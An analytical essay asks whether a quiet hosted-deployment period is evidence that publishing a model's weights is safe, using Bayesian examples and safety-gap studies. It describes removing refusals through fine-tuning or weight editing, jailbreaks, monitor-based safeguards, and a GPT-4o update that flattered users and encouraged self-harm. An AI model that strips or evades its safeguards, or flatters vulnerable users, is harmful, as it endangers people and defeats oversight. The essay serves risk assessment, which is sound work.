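# Does Hosted Deployment Reveal the Risks of Releasing a Model's Weights?

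## What a hosted service can observe and what publishing the weights changes

A stored large language model is mostly a long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts them until the model turns inputs into roughly the outputs its developer wants. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, explained in its 2024 report on open models that the weights encode what a model has learned and determine what it produces from a given input. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it, while everyone else has to go through someone who has them.

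Developers let the public use a model in two main ways. In a hosted deployment, the weights stay private on the developer's own servers, and people reach the model through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. The alternative is to publish the weights for download. A model whose weights anyone may download is "open-weight", whatever its licence. This term is more accurate than "open source", which people often use, because most such releases leave out the training code and the data, and some come with restrictive licences, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out. Other arrangements fall between the two. For example, some hosts offer fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data) and run the customised copy for the customer without handing it over.

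Some developers use a hosted-first release, in which they offer the model as a hosted service and publish its weights later, typically after weeks or months. Some risk-management guidance recommends this order so that the developer can watch for problems while it can still act on them. How much it can detect depends on what passes through its servers.

### The path of a hosted request

When a customer types a question into a chat app, the request reaches the developer's servers attached to an account, which has a history and perhaps a payment method. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, may check the request for signs of a forbidden purpose. The model then begins to respond, and it may refuse because it has been trained to decline some requests. While the model computes, a second classifier can check the intermediate numbers inside it for patterns associated with abuse,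 and a filter can inspect the answer before the customer sees it. The developer may then log the exchange, and slower tools can compare it with the account's other requests.

Of these protections, only the trained refusal is in the weights. The rest are system-level safeguards, which depend on the software around the model and on the company that runs it.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the safeguards on a model that the company places at its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. They include trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection that looks for abuse afterwards. OpenAI also gives accounts it assesses as higher-risk a stricter model, and separate monitors can halt a task midway if the model seems to be exceeding its authority. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a refusal), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against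 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so the other safeguards are still needed for the 8.5% it did not refuse.

A host can also act on what it sees. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for customers who build on GPT-5, an organisation whose requests repeatedly score as high-risk gets error messages and a warning email. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. People are also involved. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* mentions reports from users, and according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, trained staff read flagged conversations in context.

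A host can learn a good deal about who is asking, what they ask, what the model answers, and how hard they push after a refusal. It learns much less about what happens next. A person who copies an answer out of the chat window and acts on it leaves no further trace on the server, and a company that builds its own product on the API stands between the host and the product's users. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) concede that even providers with full control of their API have a narrow view of how people use the model.

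### What publication changes

A person who downloads a model's weights needs a machine to run them on, which is a real obstacle for the largest models. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000, not including the servers. Renting machines from a cloud company is often easier. Smaller models need much less hardware. For example, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate the larger model) could run on a personal computer. In all these cases the user no longer needs the developer's servers, and this has four consequences.

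Publishing the weights makes system-level safeguards optional. A developer can release its filters alongside the weights, and careful downstream companies will want them, but nobody has to switch them on. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such tools valuable to release and trivial to disable. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, which accompanied its open-weight models of August 2025, says that businesses may have to build extra safeguards to replicate the protections OpenAI runs on its own service. Businesses that want those protections will presumably build them, but someone who wants to misuse the model won't.

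Holders can also modify the weights by fine-tuning the model on new data, editing particular values directly, or merging the model with another one. This takes far less money and skill than training a model from scratch, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for the leading systems. Most people modify models for harmless reasons, such as improving performance in a language the developer neglected. But the same techniques allow refusal removal, which makes the model answer requests it would otherwise decline. Casper and colleagues report that there are already thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

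Tse and colleagues expect that only well-resourced groups will have the hardware and expertise to fine-tune the largest models. They add that one such group can remove a model's refusals and publish the modified copy, called a derivative, for ordinary users to download. The risk of misuse therefore depends less on the skill of the typical downloader than on that of the most capable person willing to share a derivative.

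Once the weights are published, the developer can't directly observe how downloaded copies are used. Requests to those copies don't pass through its servers, so it has no logs to search and no accounts to suspend. Some other companies may have records, because large models mostly run in commercial data centres, as NTIA observed, and some of the companies that serve them to customers may log their use. The developer can also examine derivatives that people post publicly, or study abuse of comparable hosted models and guess that open models are being abused in similar ways. Tse and colleagues recommend such indirect methods but acknowledge that they don't fully make up for the lost visibility. A group that runs a modified copy on its own machines and doesn't share it could avoid detection by any of these means.

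Finally, nobody can recall copies of published weights. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, one of its open-weight models, which people were downloading from the distribution site Hugging Face more than three million times a month. A site like Hugging Face can take a model down, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but people who already have the files can pass them on. The French company Mistral once published a model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server from which to delete it. A developer can also release a corrected version of an open-weight model,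 but cannot make anyone adopt it.

A developer can learn from its mistakes with a hosted model because it can fix problems as it discovers them. Publishing weights is irreversible, so evidence can affect that decision only if it exists beforehand. NTIA worried that it often won't exist in time to inform policy, since evidence of a risk serious enough to justify restricting a model's weights might appear only after release.

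### What a standard hosted service shows

The table below lists six things worth knowing before publishing a model's weights and shows whether a standard hosted service reveals each one. In a standard service, the public can send requests through an app or an API but can't fine-tune the model. The table assumes that the developer later publishes the same weights it hosted.

| What one would like to know | Does the hosted service show it? | Why |
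|---|---|---|
| Ordinary capability | Fully | Customers try the model on a huge range of everyday tasks, and the developer can study both the requests and the answers. |
| Unexpected uses | Partly | Logs can reveal uses that nobody planned for, as long as people bring them to the service. Uses that require a modified model, an offline machine or secrecy don't turn up. |
| Attempts at misuse | Partly | Classifiers and reviewers catch some of the attempts that customers make on the service. They miss well-disguised ones, and they can't catch people who stay away. |
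| Behaviour after refusal removal | Not at all | Every customer is talking to a model whose refusal training is intact. |
| Capability after fine-tuning | Not at all | No customer can train the model any further. |
| Local use | Not at all | There isn't any until the weights are out. |

A few of these entries need qualification. "Fully" fairly describes what the developer can learn about everyday tasks, but outsiders see less. Solaiman and colleagues note that a filter between users and the model can skew their impression of its performance, and that a host can swap the model for another version without announcing it. If the published weights differ from the hosted ones, even the developer's experience with the hosted model applies only partly to the published model.

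The entry for refusal removal also holds, even though people often jailbreak hosted models. A successful jailbreak shows that the weights can produce a certain harmful answer, but only for one prompt, on a service whose owner is trying to block such prompts. It reveals little about how the model would perform over weeks of work for someone who never meets a refusal. Tests that only feed a model inputs and read its outputs establish a lower bound on the worst it can do, as Tse and colleagues put it. The bound rises only when a test finds something worse, so a test that finds nothing doesn't show how far above the bound the model's worst behavior might be.

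The developer can still investigate the last rows, because it holds the weights and can strip the refusals or fine-tune the model in its own laboratory. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), by OpenAI researchers, criticizes developers of open models for measuring how often the released version refuses, when a determined attacker would fine-tune it first. The researchers instead attacked their own model before publishing it. A developer can do this with a model it has never offered to customers, and months of hosting on the standard terms add nothing to the evidence from such tests.

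### The question

Delaying the release of a model's weights also delays large benefits. With open weights, researchers can study a model's internals, which an ordinary API doesn't expose, and check a developer's safety claims for themselves. Hospitals and banks can run the model on their own machines without sending confidential data to anyone. Speakers of languages that the big companies serve badly can adapt it, and people defending computer systems can fit it to their own networks. Thinking Machines, an American developer, argues in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that without strong open models, the expertise to train and deploy AI could end up in a few laboratories, leaving everyone else less able to understand or govern it. The risks of release have grown as well, because open models are now only several months behind the best proprietary systems, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus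 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

A quiet hosted period is a hosted deployment during which nobody observed serious harm or a dangerous capability. Suppose a model has had one, and its developer now proposes to publish the same weights. How much should the quiet period lower estimates of the harm that publication would cause? This question is separate from which of the considerations above wins.

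Someone who thinks hosted deployment reveals almost nothing about the risks of releasing a model's weights could still favour the release. The developer may have fine-tuned the model for harmful tasks and found that it remained weak at them. Or equally capable weights may already be available, so that the marginal risk, meaning the risk this release adds to what existing models and tools make possible, is small. Either would be a good reason to publish, whether or not the model had ever been offered through an API.

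## The inference from a quiet hosted period to a safe release

A developer that has hosted a model for months without serious trouble will naturally feel better about publishing it. The reasoning behind that feeling runs as follows:

1. The weights the developer plans to publish are the same weights it has been hosting.
2. If publishing them were seriously dangerous, the danger would have shown during the hosted period.
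3. No serious danger showed.

So publishing the weights is acceptably safe.

The conclusion follows from the three premises. But hardly anyone would defend premise 2 as it stands, because it ignores the possibility that a danger stayed hidden by luck. A more defensible premise is that the danger would *probably* have shown, and the strength of the inference then depends heavily on how high that probability is.

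### Who recommends hosting first

Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) at UC Berkeley give the most explicit advice, in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*. They advise developers who plan to open a model at, near or above the frontier (roughly as capable as the best models of its day) to keep the weights private until after a closed or restricted release in which "no substantial risks or harms have emerged over a sufficient time period". During that release, developers should red-team the model (have people attack it to find its faults) and run other evaluations. They should publish the weights only once they are confident that they can manage the risks, including deliberate misuse. The profile does not specify how long this period should last, but it reserves the longest and deepest evaluation for models beyond the existing frontier,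 since these are the most likely to have dangerous capabilities that take time to discover.

Barrett and colleagues put this advice under a heading about switching off AI systems that misbehave, which explains much of its appeal. A developer can switch off a model it hosts, but loses that ability once it publishes the weights. Their real-world example is Grok-1, which the company xAI released in stages before publishing the weights, though they say they don't know what safety testing xAI did first. A developer can evidently follow the recommended order without giving outsiders any of the evidence that would justify publishing the weights.

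Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) describe a similar measure in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, a catalogue for people who write AI safety standards. A developer first gives trusted partners or the public access through an API, to learn what the model can do and to detect dangerous features. It then publishes the weights, perhaps after further safety training, if it is confident that the model poses minimal systemic risk (roughly, risk to society at large, with harms that can spread quickly). The catalogue explains each measure but deliberately leaves open when anyone should use it, so including this one is not an endorsement.

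When OpenAI launched its API for GPT-3 in June 2020, it gave three reasons for hosting its models instead of open-sourcing them (OpenAI 2020). Selling access would help to pay for research. The models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations besides big companies could have used them. And a host can respond to misuse. Since OpenAI couldn't predict what people would do with its models, it thought starting with an API and broadening access over time was "inherently safer" than publishing a model and discovering the harmful applications afterwards.

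That is an argument for hosting, but it doesn't settle when a developer may publish a model's weights. OpenAI had already made the inference from a quiet period to a safe release with GPT-2, an earlier and weaker model. In a comment to NTIA, OpenAI (2024) recalled that it released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, starting with a small version, and that seeing no significant misuse gave it the confidence to publish the full weights.

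Unlike the numbered argument, the Berkeley advice from Barrett and colleagues treats a quiet period as necessary before publishing a frontier model, but not as sufficient. They also pass on a separate recommendation to verify that fine-tuning doesn't compromise a model's safety controls, a check no standard hosted service could perform. Someone who thinks quiet periods prove very little could accept all of this. But a developer who follows the advice still has to decide how much of its "sufficient level of confidence" may come from the months of quiet, and that depends on the three premises.

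### What hosting teaches

The best argument for the inference begins with how little a laboratory can foresee about the misuse of its model. In 2020, OpenAI expected people to misuse GPT-3 for influence operations, and it wrote its early rules around threats like misleading political content. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company later stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including advertising dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had either not anticipated these uses or not expected so many of them.

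OpenAI also learned from a pilot study that capping the length of GPT-3's outputs had little effect on how often customers broke the rules. It had introduced the caps because people who run influence operations had been writing long misleading articles by hand, but it came to suspect that short posts might be the greater risk. It's hard to see how anyone would have discovered this without customers.

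A hosted service also exposes failures that occur under ordinary prompting, when nobody is attacking the model. Laboratory tests are poor at finding these. OpenAI complained that existing safety benchmarks were often too narrow, used a multiple-choice format, or contained prompts unlike the ones people really write. Customers of a hosted service supply real prompts. Most of the faults they find will also appear when others run the released weights. A model that encourages a distressed person's delusions on a server will do the same on a laptop. For faults like these, the premise that danger would have shown during hosting is close to true.

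Monitored hosted services attract serious attackers as well as casual ones. OpenAI worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt several state-linked hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to help with their operations. If millions of people have had access to a model, some of them skilled and malicious, and nothing terrible has come of it, that should count as some evidence about the model's risks.

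Another good argument for the inference is that the alternative to a quiet hosted period may, in practice, be very little evidence of any kind. A developer that releases the weights on the first day has no experience with real users, and it can't take the model back. It could have tested modified versions in its laboratory, but developers seldom report doing so. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harmful purposes before release.

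### Are they the same weights?

The premise that the published weights are the same as the hosted weights is the easiest to check, since the developer knows whether it has changed them. The premise is false if the developer retrains the model before release, which the measure that Gipiškis and colleagues describe explicitly allows, or if it publishes a smaller or compressed version.

Developers usually retrain a model to make it safer, and most of what they learned about the old weights will probably still apply to the new ones. But the quiet period records only how the old weights behaved. Training that removes one fault can introduce another, which customers won't have had months to find.

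Hosting is supposed to be valuable because it reveals faults that the developer can fix. But fixing them means training the model again, and then the published weights are no longer the ones with the good record. The developer could host the corrected weights for a second period, which would restore the premise but delay the release further. Or it could skip the second period and admit that its confidence in the new weights comes from something other than a hosted record.

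GPT-2 fits the argument less well than it first appears to, partly because the early stages of its release involved smaller models from the same family. The absence of misuse was therefore evidence about weaker models than the one OpenAI eventually published in full. However, people could download and modify those smaller models, which customers of a standard hosted service cannot do. In a modern hosted-first release, the developer usually observes the same model it later releases, but only while users cannot download its weights.

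### Was the period really quiet?

If a developer sees no serious danger while hosting a model, there may have been none, or the developer may have missed it. OpenAI acknowledged this after two years of hosting, and asked what kinds of safety incidents it might still be failing to detect. A developer can only report the incidents it catches, and its detection tools are initially designed to catch the misuse it expected.

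A more serious problem is how to count failed attempts. Suppose a host's filters block a hundred people who want help with a dangerous pathogen, and none of them gets anything useful. The developer can truthfully report that no harm occurred. But the blocked attempts are still evidence that releasing the weights would be risky, because they show that people want this help and the host's filters won't be there to stop them after release.

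The hacking groups raise the same difficulty. OpenAI said that it could not have disrupted them if the weights had been widely available. Its success was evidence that hosting worked, but also evidence against the safety of publishing the weights.

OpenAI ended its API waitlist and admitted everyone in supported countries after it became more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse. That confidence was a sensible reason to admit more customers to a service it monitored, but not to publish the weights, because publication would give up the ability to detect and respond to misuse. In the early days, OpenAI also reviewed each customer's application before launch, asking how risky it was and who would use it, so a quiet period under those rules partly reflects careful vetting.

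A developer that uses its hosted experience as evidence that releasing the weights would be safe should count attempted misuse as well as harms, and report which safeguards were running at the time. Without that information, a lack of harm could mean that the model is harmless or that excellent filters kept a dangerous model from causing harm.

### Would a serious danger have shown?

Most of the disagreement is about this premise. A danger of releasing the weights will show during the hosted period only if three conditions are met. The model must be able to display the danger with its refusals intact and no further training. Someone must make the relevant request to a service that keeps records. The host must then recognise the danger.

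A quiet hosted period may not mean that release is safe. A hosted model may refuse requests that it would fulfill on a laptop after its refusals are removed, a difference called the safety gap. Fine-tuning may bring out a capability that no customer saw. People with the worst intentions also have the most reason to avoid a monitored service, even if some use it anyway. And people keep improving a model after its release. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that such improvements can take a system well beyond what initial safety evaluations showed.

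The better a host's safeguards are, the less a quiet period shows about whether the model is dangerous. A dangerous model with poor safeguards will probably cause visible trouble, so a lack of incidents is informative. With excellent safeguards, there will be few incidents whether the model is dangerous or harmless, so their absence does little to distinguish the two. A developer that has invested heavily in protecting its service should therefore be less reassured by a quiet period when deciding whether to release the weights.

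Safety engineers would also want to know how close the model is to being dangerous. Gipiškis and colleagues describe a measure in which a developer demonstrates a "margin of safety" between its current model and a plausible version with dangerous capabilities, for instance by testing how well the current model performs the component tasks. A quiet period doesn't establish this margin, because the model could be far too weak to help anyone build a weapon or could become able to after a weekend of fine-tuning.

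OpenAI, which made the inference for GPT-2, no longer relies on it alone. In the same comment to NTIA, OpenAI wrote that a rigorous assessment of an open release should include testing the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. In a similar spirit, *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) lists evidence for a committee that decides on releases: which substitutes each kind of user already has, the results of malicious fine-tuning, who would gain new capabilities, how much friction the safeguards add, and what the extreme scenarios look like. Hosted access is one of the committee's options, but the list of evidence does not include a quiet hosted period.

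### A worked example

A numerical example makes it easier to see how much evidence a quiet hosted period provides that releasing the weights would be safe. **Every number in it is invented** to show how the reasoning works.

Suppose developers are thinking of publishing 1,000 models, of which 100 would lead to serious harm if published. A developer that knows nothing else about its model should put the probability that it is dangerous at 10%.

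Now each developer hosts its model for six months. Suppose half of the dangerous models could show their danger without modification. In 80% of those cases, someone makes the relevant request, and in half of those, the host recognises the problem. Hosting therefore catches 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 20% of the dangerous models, and the other 80% have a quiet period. Hosts also raise false alarms, so 5% of the harmless models have a troubled period and 95% have a quiet one.

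Of the 1,000 models, 80 dangerous ones and 855 harmless ones come through quietly. A developer whose model is in that group should now put the probability of danger at 80 out of 935, or 8.6%. Written with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the calculation is:

P(dangerous given quiet) = (0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.080 ÷ 0.935 ≈ 0.086

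Six months of quiet have reduced the probability from 10% to 8.6%.

In a worst-case fine-tuning test, by contrast, the developer removes its own model's refusals, trains it to do harmful tasks and measures how well it does them. Suppose that 20% of dangerous models would pass, because the developer's attack is weaker than the best attack in the world, and that 90% of harmless models would pass. The same formula then gives a 2.4% probability that a model that passes is dangerous.

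| What the developer learns | Chance of this if the model is dangerous | Chance of this if it isn't | Probability of danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 10% |
| Quiet hosted period | 0.80 | 0.95 | 8.6% |
| Troubled hosted period | 0.20 | 0.05 | 31% |
| Passed test on modified weights | 0.20 | 0.90 | 2.4% |
| Failed test on modified weights | 0.80 | 0.10 | 47% |

Real tests may be less accurate than the one in the example. Casper and colleagues note that there are no standard procedures for these tests, and that their results can be sensitive to the settings the testers choose. But even if 60% of dangerous models would pass the test, a pass still brings the probability of danger down to 6.9%, lower than the quiet period does. About three quarters of dangerous models would have to pass before the result was as weak a sign of safety as six quiet months.

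Hosting for longer helps less than one might expect because the quiet periods aren't independent trials. If they were, nine quiet six-month periods in a row would lower the probability about as much as the single passed test. Half of the dangerous models in the example can't display their danger until somebody modifies them, however long they are hosted. Even if every relevant request reached the service and the host recognised all of them, a quiet period could only lower the probability to 5.5%.

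A troubled period, by contrast, happens to 20 dangerous models and 45 harmless ones, so a developer who sees one should raise the probability that its model is dangerous from 10% to 20 out of 65, or 31%. On these numbers, a troubled period gives a developer much stronger grounds to withhold the weights than a quiet one gives it to release them. Quiet periods are likely whether or not a model is dangerous, and 935 of the 1,000 models have one, so a quiet period should change the developer's estimate only slightly. Trouble is rare and comes disproportionately from the dangerous models, so it should change the estimate more.

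Suppose a developer will publish only if the probability of danger is below some limit. A quiet period changes the decision from no to yes only if that limit is between 8.6% and 10%, while a passed test does so for any limit between 2.4% and 10%. A troubled period changes the decision from yes to no for any limit between 10% and 31%.

The hosted period still has value. In the example, 20 of the 1,000 models are dangerous and show trouble while hosted, and the other 45 troubled periods are false alarms. Hosting therefore gives a developer a one-in-fifty chance of catching a real danger while it can still keep the weights private, which may well be worth six months. But the advice from Barrett and colleagues is stronger as a rule about when to withhold weights than as reassurance after a quiet hosted period.

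### What would reverse the asymmetry

The asymmetry depends on the example's invented numbers. Let *s* be the chance that hosting a dangerous model produces visible trouble, and *f* the chance that hosting a harmless one does. In the example, these are 0.20 and 0.05. Trouble multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by *s*/*f*, which is 4, while a quiet period divides them by (1 − *f*)/(1 − *s*), which is only about 1.2. When *s* is larger than *f*, trouble is the stronger evidence if *s* + *f* is less than 1, and quiet is the stronger evidence if the sum is more than 1.

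If most hosted periods were troubled, the asymmetry would reverse, and a quiet period would be stronger evidence than a troubled one. Suppose that 90% of dangerous models caused visible trouble, and so did 60% of harmless ones. A quiet period would then lower the probability of danger from 10% to 2.7%, while a troubled one would raise it only to 14%. A host might get figures like these if it invited people to try to misuse the model and treated every suspicious result as trouble.

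However, a defender of the inference should focus on *s* rather than hope for false alarms. If hosting exposed 90% of dangerous models and raised false alarms about only 5% of harmless ones, trouble would still be stronger evidence than quiet, but a quiet period would reduce the probability of danger to 1.2%. That is a better result than the passed test gives in the table, and a developer could reasonably rely on it.

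There are two ways for *s* to be that high. First, the developer could change the service so that customers can do more of what the weights will let them do. Casper and colleagues mention a fine-tuning API as one possible stage before an open release. They note that a developer using it this way would typically not want to restrict the training data, because the purpose is to see realistic misuse.

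The other way is for the danger to be one that ordinary customers run into. If the main worry about a model is that it gives bad medical advice or flatters people who are unwell, a few months of use by a large and varied public would probably expose it, and a quiet period is good evidence for release. If the worry is that a small group will fine-tune the weights to help with a biological weapon, *s* may be well below the 20% in the example, and a quiet period is almost no evidence. Most frontier models raise both worries, so a developer may have to tell the public that its hosted period was reassuring about the first but provided little evidence about the second.

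## Refusals that hold on a server and fail in downloaded weights

A hosted model that gives no help with a dangerous request may lack the necessary knowledge or skill, or it may have both but be trained to refuse. A host counting harmful answers can't tell these cases apart. The difference matters once the weights are public, because anyone who has them can easily remove refusals but would find it harder to add knowledge the model never had.

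A low rate of harmful answers on a hosted service mostly measures the model's willingness to help, since the requests that would test dangerous abilities are the ones it refuses. Suppose a model receives 10,000 requests for help with pathogens and refuses 9,900 of them. The host has learned a lot about how the model responds to such requests, but it has only 100 answers for judging the model's ability to help. Those 100 aren't a fair sample either, because the model probably answered the requests that looked most innocent.

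Models vary widely in their willingness to answer biology questions. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave many models the same biology prompts and found refusal rates from 0.6%, for models including DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B, to 94.9%, for Kimi K2.6. Kimi's high refusal rate is not evidence that it knows little biology. It refused more than 90% of the prompts at every level of risk, including the benign ones. Yet it scored below 30% on *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of how well models refuse risky biology requests, so even a measure of willingness depends heavily on which questions the testers choose.

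Open-weight and closed models can be close in ability. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI found that its open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored within 1.2 percentage points of its best closed model on a test of practical know-how relevant to biological weapons. Two other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well.

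### Measuring the safety gap

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured models' willingness and ability separately, before and after removing their refusals. It tested two families of open-weight models: Meta's Llama-3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

For ability, they used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless in themselves but stand in for hazardous knowledge. The researchers counted whichever option the model considered most probable as its answer, so that a refusal couldn't hide what it knew. For willingness, they compiled 1,111 open-ended questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and an automated grader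 judged whether the model complied with each one. They then multiplied the two results:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions × compliance rate

The safety gap is this score after refusal removal minus the score before it.

Suppose a model answers 70% of the knowledge questions correctly and complies with 5% of the dangerous requests. Its score is 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035. Someone then removes its refusals, which lowers its accuracy to 68% and raises its compliance to 95%. The score is now 0.68 × 0.95 = 0.646, more than 18 times as high. A developer that compared only the knowledge scores would think the change had made the model slightly safer.

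Dombrowski and colleagues removed refusals either by fine-tuning the model on just 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers or by editing the weights directly, without training. The table below gives their biology results for the fine-tuned models. The scores and gaps in the last three columns are calculated from their rounded accuracy and compliance figures.

| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Compliance, before → after | Score before | Score after | Safety gap |
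|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.02 → 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3B | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.03 → 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama 8B | 0.73 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 70B (version 3.3) | 0.82 → 0.82 | 0.18 → 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama 405B | 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.03 → 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 0.5B | 0.51 → 0.45 | 0.74 → 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.23 | −0.15 |
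| Qwen 1.5B | 0.67 → 0.67 | 0.75 → 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.75 → 0.75 | 0.43 → 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.81 → 0.82 | 0.20 → 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.84 → 0.84 | 0.21 → 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

Except in the smallest Qwen model, accuracy barely changed, so almost all of the change was in willingness to comply. Direct editing had an even stronger effect. Every edited model with at least 7 billion parameters complied with 98% or more of the biology requests and answered harmless trivia questions about as well as before. Fine-tuning lowered trivia scores more, with Llama 8B's falling from 0.93 to 0.70. The researchers couldn't produce a good edited version of Llama 405B, the largest model, so it has only a fine-tuning result.

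The gap widens with scale in both families, though not at every step. It is smaller for Llama 70B than for Llama 8B because the unmodified 70B model already complied with 18% of the requests. The gap levels off between the two largest Qwen models.

The Llama results are evidence against relying on a hosted period with few harmful answers. As released, the 1B and 405B models score 0.01 and 0.03, so a host monitoring for harmful answers would have seen roughly the same thing from both. Without their refusals, they score 0.33 and 0.68. The larger model has far more knowledge but refuses about as reliably, so its hosted record would look just as clean even though removing its refusals exposes about twice the danger.

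These scores are crude and are not probabilities of harm. A model that guessed every answer and complied with every request would score 0.25. The table also ranks the unmodified Qwen 0.5B far above the unmodified Llama 405B because Qwen is more willing to comply, even though it is clearly the smaller threat. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy on harmless questions may overstate how well a model would answer dangerous ones. Comparing a model with its modified copy avoids some of these problems, because the same errors affect both scores.

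### Newer models

The Llama and Qwen models in that study are old. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, including the newer Qwen3 family, against nine kinds of modification. They used a different measure, a score from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing a model's answers to harmful requests are. For each model and kind of modification, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result, provided the model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning exam had fallen by no more than a tenth.

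That condition serves the same purpose as the accuracy term in the safety gap formula. When the researchers dropped the condition, one modified version of Qwen3-8B complied with harmful requests, but its exam score had fallen from 59% to 18%, making it nearly useless to an attacker.

Even with the condition in place, all 21 models scored above 0.74 for harmfulness, and the ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored 0.86 to 0.90. In a smaller set of experiments on larger models, Qwen3-32B scored 0.88 and Llama-3-70B scored 0.93. Hossain and colleagues didn't measure hazardous knowledge, so their results can't show directly whether the safety gap is still widening. But if refusals are as easy to remove from a 70-billion-parameter model as from a small one, and larger models contain more knowledge, it would be surprising if the gap had stopped growing.

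Many recent open-weight models refuse fewer dangerous requests to begin with, so there are fewer refusals for users to remove. On *BioTIER*, whose tests ran until July 2026, gpt-oss-120b had the best refusal score of any open-weight model, at 47.1%. GLM 5.2 scored 33.4% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored below 30%, while the best closed models did much better. A model that already complies with most dangerous requests has a small safety gap by the formula, but that doesn't make it safe. A hosted period is more informative for such a model, because if customers ask for dangerous help, the host can see how good the help is.

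### Why not assume that the refusals will fail?

Someone might object that we already know refusals can be removed from downloaded weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists a series of experiments on earlier models, including one in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has confirmed that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes can be enough to remove safeguards. If refusal removal is this predictable, nobody needs a hosted period to reveal it. A developer can assume that the released model will refuse nothing, and decide whether publishing it would still be acceptable.

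This is good advice, because assuming full compliance requires no testing and errs on the side of caution. In the invented example, it gives a score of 0.70 × 1 = 0.70, slightly above the 0.646 that testing would have given.

If a developer assumes its released weights will refuse nothing, it can't treat six months of refusals by the hosted model as evidence that release is safe. Any reassurance has to come from evidence that the model is *unable* to do serious harm, and a hosted service produces very little of that when its model declines dangerous requests.

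The assumption also leaves most of the difficult measurements undone. With compliance fixed at 1, the risk estimate depends on the model's ability, and a multiple-choice test is a limited measure of ability. It doesn't show whether the model could help someone work out why an experiment failed or keep a long project on track. It also doesn't show how much further training towards a harmful goal would improve the model, which a worst-case fine-tuning test is meant to measure.

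Developers also seem to act on the assumption less often than you would expect, given how obvious it is. Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed what leading open-weight developers had published by mid-2025. Alibaba reported low compliance rates for Qwen-2.5, apparently without testing the safeguards against attack. Meta described its risk assessments for weapons without giving methods or results, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations at all.

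### Refusals lost by accident

A holder can also remove many of a model's refusals by accident. Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on conversations in which every answer was safe, and many of those answers were refusals. Training on 50 of these conversations raised Llama 8B's compliance with the dangerous biology requests from 0% to 74%. Training on 1,000 raised it to 86%, more than the 51 deliberately harmful examples did. Llama 405B's compliance rose from 3% to 60% with 50 conversations and to 77% with 1,000. Qwen 72B's rose from 21% to 97% and 94%, respectively.

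Hossain and colleagues found a milder effect. After harmless fine-tuning, an ordinary Llama-3-8B had an average harmfulness score of 0.35, compared with 0.85 after deliberate attacks. Both studies found an accidental loss, but its size is uncertain because they used different data and measures.

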